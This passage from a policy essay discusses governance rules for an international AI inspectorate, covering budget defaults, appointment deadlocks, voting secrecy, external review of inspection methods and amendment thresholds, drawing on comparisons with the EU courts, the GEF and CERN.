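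Under the strong rules, the budget would be the easiest target, because a minority can block it. If the inspectorate had to close whenever its members failed to agree on a budget, a leading state could threaten to shut it down without breaking a rule. The previous year's budget should therefore continue automatically, adjusted for inflation.

Appointments have the same weakness. If a new head needs a double majority, a group of states can keep the post empty, and a deputy they prefer may run the inspectorate for years. A rule could let the assembly choose between the two leading candidates by simple majority after 90 days of deadlock.

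No voting rule can protect a small member whose exports depend on the state asking for its vote. Secret ballots would help with appointments, because the larger state could not check how the member voted. They would be a poor way to decide on findings, because the public should know which governments voted to overturn one.

It also makes sense to give dissatisfied states one legitimate way to seek changes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise organizations to hold regular reviews with all their members rather than respond to complaints one at a time. A review every two years would let a state argue for new rules in front of the others.

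### Who corrects the inspectors?

Rules that protect a body from capture may also prevent anyone from correcting its mistakes. Suppose the inspectors rely in good faith on an outdated test and keep clearing dangerous models. The head has committed no misconduct, so the tribunal cannot let the members dismiss her, and she may have five years left in her term.

Research on courts suggests that this conflict is real. Hermansen and Naurin argue that renewable terms at the EU's court make judges accountable and encourage them to perform well. *Shaping the Bench* found that governments there consider both a judge's ideology and a judge's impact when they decide on reappointment, so they can drop a judge for achieving little or for holding views they dislike. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights cannot seek another term, and *Judicial Self Government and the Sui Generis Case of the European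 Court* describes accountability there as limited, perhaps as a direct consequence of independence.

The inspectorate can avoid part of this conflict by making its methods easier to change than its findings or its head. An outside panel could rerun a random sample of inspections each year and publish the errors. If the panel found that a test no longer worked, the inspectorate would have to replace the test and re-examine the models it had cleared. The panel could report to the inspectorate's council rather than to its head, as the GEF's evaluation office does. Two damning reviews in a row might also count as incapacity, so that the tribunal could let the members remove a head who was honest but incompetent. This would give governments a reason to influence the panel, but to remove a head they would have to influence the tribunal as well.

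The rules may also be wrong. The GEF's members can amend its rules only by consensus, and an amendment to CERN's treaty needs written acceptance from every member. If 40 states each had an independent 98 percent chance of accepting a sensible change, there would be only a 45 percent chance that all of them would accept it. Because AI moves so fast, a double majority of three quarters would be safer than unanimity.

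These protections suit an inspectorate that can only report what it finds. They would be dangerous in a body that built the most advanced AI itself, because governments could not remove its head for seven years, and that head would control systems none of them could match. CERN's rule, which lets two thirds of the members dismiss a director without giving a reason, would suit such a body better.
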